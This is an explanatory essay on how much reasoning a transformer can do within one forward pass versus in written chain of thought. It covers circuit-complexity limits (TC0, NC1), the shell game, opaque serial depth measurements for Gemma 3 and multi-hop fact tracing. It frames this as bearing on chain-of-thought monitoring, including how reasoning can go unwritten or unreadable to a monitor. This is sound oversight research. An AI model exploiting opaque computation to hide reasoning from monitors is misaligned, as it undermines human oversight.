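# Computation within and across tokens in large language models, and whether predicting consequences needs more than one token

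## Forward passes, written tokens and what it means to predict a consequence

A large language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. To generate text, a program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the network again. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design introduced in 2017.

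A transformer can work something out within a single forward pass, the run of the network that produces the next token, where intermediate results exist only as numbers inside the network. It can also write intermediate results into the text and use them in later passes, which is known as chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) bases a method of oversight on this difference, because a monitor can read the reasoning that a model has to write down. How much reasoning has to be written down is therefore a practical question, especially for predictions of an action's consequences, since planning depends on them.

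### How a transformer produces a token

Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, write out the whole procedure for models of the GPT type. A token's place in the text is its position. For the token x at position t, the network looks up one list of numbers that stands for the token and another that stands for the position, and adds them:

e = W_e[x] + W_p[t]

The sum is the starting hidden state, the list of numbers the network holds at that position. A stack of layers then updates the hidden state at every position, one layer after another. Within a layer, an attention step brings in information from other positions, and a small feed-forward network processes each position separately. Both add their results to the hidden state rather than overwriting it.

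Attention works by matching. From the hidden state at the current position, the layer computes a query q. From each position u, up to and including the current one, it computes a key k_u and a value v_u. The weight on position u is

α_u = exp(q·k_u / √d) / Σ_w exp(q·k_w / √d)

where d is the length of the key, and the output is the weighted sum of the values, Σ α_u v_u. A mask sets the weight of all later positions to zero, so a hidden state never depends on text to its right. Real models run many such attention heads side by side in each layer.

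After the last layer, the network turns the hidden state at the final position into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. That completes one forward pass. The program then samples a token using a setting called temperature. At zero, it always takes the most probable token, and higher values make less probable tokens more likely to be chosen.

The sampled token now becomes part of the input. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) writes this loop as S_{k+1} = S_k ⊕ M(S_k), where S_k is the text after k rounds, M is the model and ⊕ means "append". Because of the mask, a new token cannot change the hidden states to its left, so in practice the software stores their keys and values and computes only the new position each round.

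### The shell game

Predicting a consequence means working out what state would follow a given action. We can write this as s' = T(s, a), where s is the present state, a is the action, T is the transition rule and s' is the resulting state. For k actions in a row, we apply T k times, each time to the previous result. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) gives the general version, in which the next state follows a probability distribution, p(s' | s, a), and the agent observes only part of the state.

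A shell game shows the idea without those complications. Five cups stand in a row, with a ball under the second. Someone swaps the cups in places 2 and 5, then those in 1 and 3, then 5 and 4, then 4 and 1. The task is to say where the ball ends up. The state is the ball's place, and a swap changes it only if it involves that place. So the ball moves from 2 to 5, stays there during the second swap, then moves to 4 and finally to 1. Here k is 4, but a prompt can list any number of swaps.

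This is close to a standard problem in the field. *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix Scannable Models* (2025) describes tracking rearrangements of five objects as the formal version of the cups-and-balls challenge, and Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* that such problems have become a testbed for the limits of sequence models. These problems are useful tests because T is trivial. The model has no obscure fact to recall and no uncertainty to weigh, so any difficulty comes from the number of steps.

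Even so, k actions do not always require k steps in sequence. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) describes several orders in which a transformer could do the calculation. It could follow the swaps from left to right, updating the state each time, or it could combine neighbouring swaps before using the starting position. In the example, the first two swaps together send place 2 to place 5, and the last two send place 5 to place 1, so all four send place 2 to place 1. The two pairs do not depend on each other, so a network can handle them at the same time. Four swaps then take two rounds of combination instead of four updates, and eight swaps take three rounds. This shortcut is not available for many real actions. It works here because the combined effect of several swaps is another rearrangement, which a few numbers describe completely.

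The shell game is also unrepresentative because the effect of a single real action can take many steps to work out. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a language model trained to predict what a computer environment will return, given the history and an agent's latest action. In one case, the agent runs a Python script and the correct prediction is an out-of-memory error, which depends on the dimensions of the arrays and how the program allocates memory. This is one action, so k is 1, but evaluating T takes several steps. *ProRAC* (2025) discusses a related difficulty, traditionally called the ramification problem, in which an action can have many unlisted indirect effects that follow only from the constraints of the domain. The number of actions is therefore a poor measure of how much computation a prediction needs, except in problems designed to make the two match.

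### Where a model can keep an intermediate result

Suppose the prompt lists the four swaps and the model must answer immediately. To answer "1", it may first need to determine that the ball was at 5.

One place for that fact is a later layer at the same position. At the last token of the prompt, one layer could compute that the ball is at 5 after two swaps, and a layer above it could use this to compute that the ball is at 4 after three.

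The fact could also be represented at another position. The network computes hidden states for every token in the prompt, so the hidden state where the text describes the second swap could encode the ball's place after that swap, and attention could carry this information to later positions. Similarly, according to the essay *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, models retrieve information such as the Eiffel Tower's location as soon as they read "The Eiffel Tower", even though the next word is almost certainly "is" and predicting it does not require the location. A later position can then use the location.

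In both places, a layer can read only what the layers below it have produced, at its own position or an earlier one. In the diagrams in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), information within a pass travels "up" or "right" and never down. Layer 10 cannot use a result that first appears in layer 30, at any position. A longer prompt allows more parallel computation but does not add layers. Storing keys and values does not remove the restriction either. As Levy and colleagues point out, the model could recompute everything they contain from the tokens, and a new position reads them layer by layer just as if it had recomputed them.

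The model can avoid this restriction by writing the fact down. If it outputs "after two swaps the ball is at 5", those tokens enter at the first layer, and every layer can use them in the next step. Korbak and colleagues stress that this is the only route from later layers back to earlier ones in an ordinary transformer. Some newer designs have other routes. A looped transformer runs some of its layers more than once per token, and some experimental models feed the final hidden state back in as input without turning it into a word.

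A written token can carry much less information than a hidden state, however. In one test model that Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe, a hidden state has 2,048 numbers, while the vocabulary has 151,936 tokens, so one token can carry at most about 17 bits. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person who solves a problem at a whiteboard, loses all memory every ten seconds and may add one word each time. Such a person would write down results, perhaps in abbreviations that nobody else could follow, and leave out most of the working. So a model can depend on its written tokens even when they are an incomplete or unreadable account of its computation.

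### Anticipating, predicting and choosing

Discussions of whether language models "think ahead" often run together abilities that can occur separately.

A model can anticipate later text without predicting the effect of any action. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports a simple case in which Qwen-3 models represent the word "accountant" before writing it, which causes them to write "an" rather than "a". This doesn't require the model to work out how a situation would change if someone acted on it. Zhu similarly distinguishes passive prediction, in which a model learns how observations tend to follow one another, from action-conditioned prediction, in which it learns how an environment responds to actions. Only an action-conditioned model can compare what would happen under two different swaps.

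*From Tokens to States* (2026) shows that any language model fits the definition of a world model if the state is the text so far, the action is the next token and the transition rule T appends that token. This is correct, but it adds to the confusion because T then predicts only how the text changes when a token such as "5" is appended, while the consequences at issue in the shell game concern the ball.

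Choosing an action because of its predicted result is a further step. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* defines it as doing X because the system forecasts that X will lead to a preferred outcome Y. In the shell game, this would mean finding a swap that brings the ball to place 3 and choosing it for that reason. Good choices alone do not prove that a system works this way. In Arbital's example, a program that has learned to play Pong may repeat the moves that won before, without modeling what happens when the paddle moves. Reinforcement learning has long had methods of both sorts. Model-based methods test candidate actions on a predictive model, while model-free methods learn from experience which actions bring reward. When the rules change, actions learned from experience still suit the old environment.

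A model may also predict a consequence and still not act on the prediction. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, gave two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, a toy file system in which they had to archive unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. Occasionally a notice announced that a file's lock had flipped, without giving the new value, so the model had to work out the current state from the history. Without written reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file hit a locked one, compared with about 2% with reasoning. Of its 112 violations on log files without reasoning, 106 involved files that the history plainly described as locked and that no notice had since changed, so trouble tracking flips does not explain most of these errors. In a separate test on saved prompts, the researchers put a correct table of all the locks directly before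 the command. Qwen3-8B still aimed at a locked file in 32% of its attempts, compared with 6% after its own reasoning. Much of the benefit of written reasoning therefore came from connecting a known state to a permitted action, and scoring only the actions would not show whether the prediction or the choice went wrong.

### What "must" can mean

The claim that a model must spread such predictions across several tokens has at least three readings, and they call for different evidence.

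On the strongest reading, there is some rule T for which no network with a fixed number of layers can, even in principle, give the right answer for every k unless it writes something down. Experiments cannot settle this, because a correct answer at k = 40 is consistent with the claim and a wrong one may only reflect poor training. That requires a mathematical argument about how many sequential steps the layers can carry out. The claim also makes sense only if the depth stays fixed. In *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, a dialogue between the writers habryka and dxu, habryka grants that one forward pass could do any task that humans can do, though it might have to be extremely long.

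The claim may instead be that no existing model gets the answer without writing. This is an empirical claim about current models, and one new model can overturn it. Korbak and colleagues use "necessity to think out loud" for cases where models cannot complete a task otherwise, which covers both this reading and the strongest one. They distinguish this necessity from a propensity to reason in writing. The distinction is important because a model that writes out four swaps may have been able to answer without doing so.

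Or the claim may be only that predictions are less reliable without writing. Mouseli and Moayedi tested this more directly than their violation rates do, by asking the models whether particular files were locked. They scored the answers on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When flips had made the last stated value wrong, Qwen3-8B scored 0.28 without reasoning, so it tended to give the outdated value. It scored 0.77 after its own reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.56 either way, so writing did not help it. These episodes contained at most three flips, and the layers of a modern transformer can easily invert a value three times in one pass. The low scores therefore reflect what these two models had learned, not a limit of the architecture.

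habryka and dxu disagreed largely about how much a model can compute in a single forward pass. habryka could easily picture a model searching through possible futures over a whole written completion, but found it hard to picture this within one pass. dxu's counterexample was AlphaZero, the game-playing program. Its network proposes a move in a single pass, but it was trained to imitate the results of searches through 800 positions, so dxu expected the computation in that pass to involve moves beyond the next one. For language models, the questions are how much of predicting a consequence fits into one forward pass, in which models, and how much reliability they lose by not writing the steps down. Another question is whether a model that makes such predictions has one general process for it or many narrow ones.

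## How many steps in sequence a fixed stack of layers can carry out

A transformer with 32 layers applies the same 32 layers whether the prompt lists four swaps or four thousand. Pairwise combination uses these layers well because the number of rounds grows much more slowly than the number of swaps, but it still grows. Whether some other method could handle any number of swaps in a fixed number of rounds is a question for circuit complexity, the field that studies how far a calculation can run in parallel.

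### Eight swaps in three rounds

Suppose someone makes the four swaps from the earlier example (2 and 5, 1 and 3, 5 and 4, 4 and 1) and then four more (1 and 4, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, 2 and 5). A five-digit code can describe the combined effect of any run of swaps. The first digit is the place where the cup from place 1 ends up, the second is the place where the cup from place 2 ends up, and so on. The code 12345 means that every cup ends up where it started.

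| Round | Combined effects |
|---|---|
| 1 | Swaps 1–2: 35142; swaps 3–4: 42351; swaps 5–6: 43215; swaps 7–8: 15324 |
| 2 | Swaps 1–4: 31452; swaps 5–8: 23514 |
| 3 | Swaps 1–8: 52143 |

To join two codes, the network uses each digit of the earlier code as a position in the later one and copies the digit it finds there. In the last round, the second digit of 31452 is 1 and the first digit of 23514 is 2, so the second digit of the final code is 2. A ball that starts under the second cup therefore ends up back in place 2. Following the ball one swap at a time gives the same answer after eight updates.

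Each round halves the number of codes, so 1,024 swaps take 10 rounds and about a million take 20. Doubling the length of the game adds one round.

### Two classes of circuit

A circuit is a network of simple operations, called gates, that runs from inputs to an output without loops. Its size is the number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is the number of operations that must happen one after another. Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so theorists study families with one circuit for every length n and ask how size and depth grow with n.

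Circuits in the class NC1 have gates with at most two inputs, a size that grows no faster than some power of n, and a depth that grows in proportion to log n. Pairwise combination in the shell game fits this description because joining two five-digit codes takes a fixed number of gates and there are log n rounds.

The class TC0 has the same limit on size, but the depth must stay constant however long the input becomes. A gate may take any number of inputs, and a threshold gate outputs 1 when enough of its inputs are 1. Threshold gates can count, so a TC0 circuit can add n numbers in a constant number of steps. NC1 contains everything in TC0, because a tree of two-input gates with logarithmic depth can replace a threshold gate. Most complexity theorists believe that NC1 also contains problems that TC0 does not.

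### Why the layers stay within TC0

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC0. Limited precision means that a hidden state holds at most c log n bits, where n is the input length and c is a constant. The proof replaces each part of the transformer with a shallow circuit.

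A list of c log n bits can take only n^c different values. A lookup table with n^c rows can therefore compute any function of it, and a circuit of depth 3 can implement the table. One table gives the attention score between two positions, another multiplies a hidden state by its attention weight, and a third computes the feed-forward step, which makes a depth of 9. The layer also needs two sums over all n positions, one to normalize the attention weights and one to combine the hidden states. These sums have too many inputs for a table, but a threshold circuit can do each of them in some constant depth D. With d layers, and a depth of 3 for the initial hidden states, the total is

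3 + (9 + 2D)d

A transformer is a constant-depth circuit, meaning its depth doesn't depend on the input length n. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that this limit comes from the same parallelism that makes transformers practical to train at scale, and that any equally parallel architecture would have a similar one.

The TC0 limit doesn't depend much on the assumption about precision. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends it to precision far higher than anyone could use in practice. For the low precision of real hardware, Li, Liu and colleagues proved a tighter limit in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024). They note that real computers round after every addition, so the order of additions affects the result. If the precision stays constant and the model rounds in this way, a fixed-depth transformer falls within AC0, a smaller class without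 threshold gates. On long enough inputs, such a model cannot compute whether a count is odd or even. Li, Liu and colleagues left open whether the TC0 limit holds under this kind of rounding for floating-point numbers whose precision grows with log n.

More importantly, n has to grow without limit. A hidden state of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each holds 32,768 bits, so the lookup table in the proof would need 2^32,768 rows. The theorem is still correct for such a model, but it doesn't give a prompt length at which the model must start to fail. Merrill and Sabharwal say that transformers may easily solve short instances of problems outside TC0.

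### Three cups and five cups

With three cups, a constant number of steps is enough for any number of swaps. Number the places 0, 1 and 2. Swapping places a and b then sends a ball at place x to

a + b − x (mod 3)

where "mod 3" means the remainder after division by 3. The formula also covers a ball that the swap doesn't touch. For instance, swapping 0 and 1 leaves a ball at 2 where it is, since 0 + 1 − 2 = −1, which is 2 mod 3. Write r for the sum a + b of each swap. After three swaps the ball is at r3 − r2 + r1 − x, and a longer game just continues the alternating sum. The network can compute all the terms at the same time and add them up in one go, which a TC0 circuit can do at constant depth.

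The file locks in Mouseli and Moayedi's tests are an even simpler case. Each flip switches a lock between two states, so its current state depends only on its initial state and whether the number of flips is odd.

Five cups have no such formula. Barrington proved in 1986 that tracking rearrangements of five objects is NC1-complete, so a very simple translation can turn any problem in NC1 into a long shell game with five cups. The central trick is to compute "a and b" by moving cups. A series of moves A shifts all five cups around a cycle if condition a holds, and otherwise does nothing. Series B does the same for condition b, with a different cycle. The full sequence is A, then B, then A in reverse, then B in reverse. If either condition fails, all the moves cancel. If both hold, the moves need not cancel, because their order matters, and the two cycles can be chosen so that the result again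 shifts all five cups around a cycle.

One can therefore nest the trick inside itself. Each level makes the series four times as long, so a circuit of logarithmic depth turns into a series of polynomial length. With three or four cups, the nested series always cancel after a few levels, so the construction fails.

A constant-depth method for five cups would therefore give a constant-depth method for every problem in NC1. Li and colleagues combine this with the limit on transformers. If TC0 and NC1 are different, no fixed-depth transformer with logarithmic precision (and, in their version, no exponent bits) can solve the five-cup problem at every length without writing out intermediate steps.

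The separation of TC0 from NC1 was still unproved as of 10 August 2026, according to *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online list of open problems. Existing lower bounds are far from what a proof would require. In *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits*, Chen, Tal and Wang (2026) showed that circuits with only two levels of threshold gates need about n^2.5 gates to compute a certain very hard function, the first improvement in a decade. To separate the two classes, a proof would have to rule out circuits whose size is any power of n, at every constant depth, for a much easier function.

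There may be a less direct way to prove that the two classes differ. According to *TC0 wires*, a threshold circuit of depth d that decides whether a count is odd needs at least n^(1 + c^−d) wires, with c about 2.41. Proving a bound of the same form for an NC1-complete problem, for every c greater than 1, would separate the classes. A proof that the classes are equal would instead remove the known obstacle to solving the five-cup game at constant depth, but it would not show that a transformer could learn the method.

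### What written steps add

A model that writes down the ball's position after each swap does the same small amount of work in every pass, so tracking n swaps takes about n written tokens and a constant number of layers.

Li and colleagues generalize this to any circuit. They order the gates so that each gate comes after the gates it depends on. The position information specifies the type of the next gate and where to find its two inputs. Attention retrieves the two values, the feed-forward network computes the gate's output, and the model writes that output as the next token. That token enters at the first layer, so the full stack of layers is available again for the following gate. A constant-depth transformer that writes T steps can therefore compute anything a circuit with T gates can.

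For the five-cup problem, a number of steps proportional to n is enough. If the number of steps can grow as any power of n, the model can solve every problem in P/poly, the class of problems with circuits of polynomial size. This class includes every problem that an ordinary computer program can solve in polynomial time. Unlike real models, the model in the theorem has a hidden state that grows in proportion to log n, so that each position can have its own address, and its weights may be different for each input length.

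Very short reasoning doesn't lift the limit. If a model writes only about log n tokens on an input of length n, the number of different texts it could write is no more than some power of n. A circuit can try all of them at once and keep the one the model would have produced, which adds only constant depth. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) had earlier reached a similar conclusion with a looser bound, finding that a logarithmic number of steps adds little, while a linear number adds real power on sequential problems. These results also concern growing inputs, so a few written words may still help a particular model on a particular prompt.

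### Letting the depth grow

The alternative to writing is a deeper network, and the shell game suggests that the depth need not grow fast. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that a depth proportional to log n is enough to recognize any regular language on inputs of length n. Regular languages are the problems that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve by reading its input from left to right, and they include the shell game. The same weights work for every length if the network repeats a block of layers more often on longer inputs. An ordinary transformer with enough separate layers can do the same computation up to some maximum length.

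They calculate that a transformer can handle inputs of up to 107 symbols with 32 layers and about 440,000 with 80 layers. The 48 extra layers double the length twelve times, or once for every four layers. If each symbol stands for one swap, a 32-layer model could follow about a hundred swaps in a single pass. These lengths are guaranteed for one construction in an idealized transformer that attends only to the best-matching positions, and a better construction might handle longer inputs.

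The same paper compares adding layers with adding width or written steps. Assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ, a network of fixed depth would need its width to grow faster than any power of n to recognize the hardest regular languages, or its number of written steps to grow faster than log n. Adding layers therefore works much better than widening them for this kind of problem.

Logarithmic depth is also enough for graph connectivity, which means deciding whether a path joins two points in a network. If the points are states and the links are possible moves, the problem is whether one state can lead to another. 32 layers are calculated to handle up to 128 points, and 80 layers up to 2.1 billion.

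### Chains of lookups

In many predictions, each fact determines which fact the model must look for next. *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) studies a simple version of this, called k-hop lookup. In the string "baebcabebdea", the last letter is "a". The previous "a" is followed by "b", so the answer after one hop is "b". The nearest "b" before that one is followed by "c", so the answer after two hops is "c".

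They constructed a transformer that does this in ⌊log2 k⌋ + 2 layers (the brackets mean rounding down), rather than the k steps the task seems to need. It again works by doubling. Once every position has a pointer to the place one hop away, the next layer can follow the pointer stored at that place to get a pointer two hops away, and the layer after that reaches four hops. Every position has to do this at once, including those that turn out not to be on the trail.

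They also showed that the depth must grow at least in proportion to log k if the network is narrow compared with k and k grows as a suitable power of the input length. The proof relies on an unproved conjecture that parallel machines with limited memory need about log N rounds of communication to tell one ring of N points from two rings of half the size.

They then trained small models with two to six layers on strings of 100 letters. The four-layer models learned up to 4 hops, the five-layer models up to 8 and the six-layer models up to 16, as the formula predicts, and the attention patterns resembled those in the construction. By contrast, a one-layer model that writes out its steps has to write at least k tokens to make k hops, unless it is very wide.

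Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules*, tried to find the maximum number of steps that L layers can carry out. Their prompts list pairs such as (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 4), possibly out of order, and then give a starting number. They assume that the first layer joins the two numbers in each pair, and that every later layer can only combine positions that share a number. They also assume that a hidden state can hold everything it collects.

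Under these rules, the last position can collect between 2^(L−1) and 3^(L−1) items of information. It collects the lower number when the pairs are in order and each layer joins two stretches of the chain. In the most favourable order, each layer can join a stretch to one at each end, which triples its length. Some of the collected items lie behind the starting point, so the number of useful reasoning steps is smaller, between 2^(L−1) − 1 and (3^(L−1) − 1)/2. The lower number of steps equals the number of hops that Sanford and colleagues' construction can make in L layers.

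For three layers, the formula gives 3 steps in any order and 4 in a favourable one. Tian and colleagues trained three-layer models and found 99.6% accuracy on 3 steps, 46.1% on 4 and 25.1% on 5. Accuracy on 3 steps depended heavily on width, and the narrowest model got only 9.6% right. For large models, the formula's numbers have no practical meaning. At 60 layers, the lower one is over 500 million billion steps, so something else must limit the model long before then, such as the capacity of its hidden states or what it learned in training.

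### When combined effects become too large

Five digits describe the combined effect of any series of swaps, but in general, describing the combined effect of several actions takes a table that gives the final state for every possible starting state. A control panel with 20 on-off switches has 1,048,576 states, so if an action can change the switches in arbitrary ways, the table for two actions in a row may need over a million entries. With 30 switches, it may need about a thousand times as many. Following the actions in order takes much less memory, since the model only has to keep the current setting of each switch.

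Some large systems avoid this problem. If each action only flips certain switches out of 20, then 20 bits are enough to record which switches have flipped an odd number of times. But a short description of the combined effect doesn't guarantee a faster way to compute it. If a number is replaced at each step by its square modulo some large number N, the combined effect of k steps is to raise the starting number to the power 2^k, modulo N. Without the factors of N, nobody knows a generally faster way to find the result than to square k times. Li and colleagues use repeated squaring as a test problem for this reason, along with computing the output of an arbitrary circuit. Under standard assumptions, neither problem has a highly parallel solution.

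Choosing actions is harder still. Merrill and Sabharwal include planning in their 2022 list of problems that fixed-depth transformers cannot solve exactly at every size. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to a similar result for Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent whose actions have uncertain effects. Under widely believed conjectures, even circuits of logarithmic depth cannot solve the planning problem for these processes, although an ordinary computer can in polynomial time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to plan much within one forward pass.

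### Measuring the depth of a particular model

The theorems describe how depth must grow, but they give no number for a model that already exists. Counting layers is one option, but designers disagree about what counts as a layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore apply circuit depth to individual networks. They allow gates that combine two numbers by an operation such as addition, multiplication or taking the maximum, and gates that apply a reasonably smooth function to one number. For a network that computes a function f,

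Depth(f) = the smallest longest-path length among all circuits of polynomial size that compute f

where "polynomial" refers to the number of parameters. Without the limit on size, a gigantic lookup table would make every function look shallow.

Opaque serial depth is defined relative to points in the computation marked as interpretable, typically the written tokens. Each marked point u is a function f_u of the marked points that feed into it, and the opaque serial depth is the largest Depth(f_u). In an ordinary transformer this is the depth of one forward pass, however much the model writes. If a model feeds hidden states back into itself instead of readable words, the depths of the successive passes add up.

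Nobody can find the shallowest circuit for a large network, but the depth of any circuit that computes the same function is an upper bound on the minimum depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out such bounds by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models and wrote a program that computes them automatically. In these bounds, T is the number of tokens in the text.

| Model | Bound by hand | At maximum length | Automatic bound |
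|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log2 T | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log2 T | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log2 T | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log2 T | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The smallest model has 26 layers, so its depth of 4,490 works out to about 170 operations in sequence per layer. Many of those operations add up long lists of numbers, so a depth of 4,490 doesn't mean that the model can follow 4,490 swaps. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 to the depth.

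In 2026, the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research proposed a variant called NLS depth. A gate can be any function that takes two 32-bit values and returns one, and a fixed limit of 10^26 gates replaces the polynomial limit on size. One gate can therefore do more, such as multiply and add in a single operation, or take two 16-bit numbers in each input. For Gemma 3 1B, this gives a depth of 73 for each of the 22 layers with short-range attention, 79 for each of the 4 layers with full attention and 32 for choosing the output token, for a total of 1,954. That is less than half of the bound derived by hand for the same model, so figures are comparable only if they come from the same method.

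Redwood Research is also more specific about which tokens count as interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this largely to judgement, and suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the marked points. In NLS depth, a token counts if the model originally learned its meaning from human-readable material and nobody has since repurposed it for a different kind of data. It still counts if later training makes the reasoning hard to read. With this definition, researchers can calculate the measure before training, but a low value does not guarantee a readable chain of thought.

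The measure can also overstate what a model can do. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, has an unusually high NLS depth because each of its 61 layers runs two long normalization procedures, which add about 12,200 to the depth across all layers. But each procedure takes in only 16 numbers and uses no learned parameters, so Redwood Research attributes the high figure to a flaw in the definition.

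Despite such cases, depth has grown slowly overall. Redwood Research found that no open-weight model that reasons in text exceeds a depth of 17,000, and that depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters per token. If training compute keeps growing at its current rate, they expect depth to double only every three to four years. Larger models of the usual design may therefore store more and compute more in parallel, but they gain few sequential steps.

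### What training finds

All these results concern what some setting of the weights could compute, and training may not find that setting. Li and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on rearrangements of five objects. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly around 20%, the same as guessing among five answers, while models that learned to write each intermediate arrangement solved the task. The theorem leads us to expect this, but at any given length a deep enough network can solve the task by combining rearrangements in pairs, and training may have missed that solution.

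In other experiments, training came close to the theoretical solution. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) found that the depth models needed to learn hard regular languages grew with the logarithm of the input length, as the theory predicts. These experiments and those on k-hop lookup used models trained specifically for the task, whereas a language model learns from general text, in which long games with cups are rare.

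*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) shows that gradient descent, the standard training method, can train a transformer to use a general algorithm for connectivity, but only with the right training data. The paper also cites work in which frontier language models were almost perfect on small graphs, and other work in which the task became harder for transformers to learn as the graphs grew. A model with enough layers for a prediction can therefore still fail at it if it has learned a method that works only on small cases.

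## How intermediate results pass from layer to layer

In the shell game, the prompt contains everything the model needs. Many predictions also depend on facts that the model learned in training and stores in its weights. For example, to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model can first recall that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. This is a two-hop question, and Texas is the intermediate result. If the model has to answer immediately, it can represent Texas only in its hidden states, so researchers have to look for it there.

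Researchers use probes, small classifiers that read a piece of information from hidden states. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may never use it. Researchers therefore also intervene by changing a hidden state and checking whether the output changes accordingly.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, answers this question. Single neurons in the model are hard to interpret because each one responds to many unrelated things, so they trained a substitute for the feed-forward networks, made of 30 million "features". Each feature is active on few inputs, and many correspond to a recognizable concept such as Texas. The researchers could then calculate how much each feature contributed to the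 others and to the answer for a given prompt.

On the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activated features that push the model to name a capital. Together, the two paths raised the probability of "Austin". The model also had a path from Dallas to Austin that did not use the Texas features.

This analysis describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the real one. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features, which they had found by asking the same question about Oakland. The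 model answered "Sacramento" even though the prompt still contained "Dallas", so a memorized link between Dallas and Austin cannot explain this answer.

Lindsey and colleagues chose to present cases where their method worked, and they estimate that it gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can show that Texas contributes to the answer, but not why attention carries that information to the right position.

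### When the middle fact appears

The earlier study *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) looked more closely at positions and layers, using prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The text up to "Imagine" is enough for the model to identify John Lennon, and the model has to produce "Yoko Ono" at "is".

The Patchscopes method reads a hidden state by copying it into a different prompt. This prompt lists short descriptions of a country, an actor and a company, and ends with a placeholder. The copied state replaces the placeholder, and the model continues the text. If the model writes about John Lennon, the hidden state encoded him. The table gives the average layer at which Patchscopes first found each item, for questions the model answered correctly. The column headings use the Lennon example, but the averages cover many questions.

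| Model | Number of layers | Lennon at "Imagine" | Lennon at "is" | Ono at "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 11.4 | 14.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 |

In all four models, the middle fact appears at "Imagine" several layers before the answer appears at "is". The order at "is" itself is less clear. In the two Llama 3 models, the answer becomes readable there slightly earlier than the middle fact. But these averages cover different sets of questions, because Patchscopes detected the middle fact at the last position in fewer than half of these two models' cases.

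Biran and colleagues also blocked attention from "Imagine" to "is" in seven layers at a time and checked whether the model stopped answering correctly. With this test and their readings of the hidden states, they detected a transfer between the two positions in 78% to 97% of correctly answered questions, depending on the model. The transfer happened mostly in the middle layers. Typically, then, early layers identify Lennon, middle layers carry information about him to the last position, and later layers find his spouse.

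### Facts in the wrong layer

This sequence can fail because the model's factual knowledge is in its weights, and each layer has its own weights, even though all layers have the same structure. Suppose only layers 5 to 10 contain the fact that Lennon's spouse was Ono. If the prompt names Lennon, those layers can look up his spouse. If the prompt says "the performer of Imagine", the information that this is Lennon may not reach the last position until layer 15, after layers 5 to 10 have run. The model then can't combine the two facts, though it has both, unless a later layer also contains the fact about Ono.

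Biran and colleagues tested this idea on questions that a model got wrong even though it answered both halves correctly. They took a hidden state from a later layer, put it back into an earlier layer at the same position, and continued the computation from there, so that the facts stored in the early layers could be used again. This produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of these questions, depending on the model and the position.

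A question counted as solved if any combination of source and target layer worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 combinations. So these figures show how often a suitable second pass exists, not how much accuracy one could gain in practice. Jan, Tahory and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Patching*, instead always copied from layer 15 to layer 8 of Llama 2 7B and used a classifier to choose the positions. Accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 18.5% to 23.6%, compared with 27.4% when the model wrote out its reasoning. The classifier chose almost every position, so the method did little more than run some layers again, yet it gained more than half as much accuracy as writing out the reasoning did. The gain may be somewhat smaller on new questions, because the classifier's training examples apparently came from the same set of 1,024 questions.

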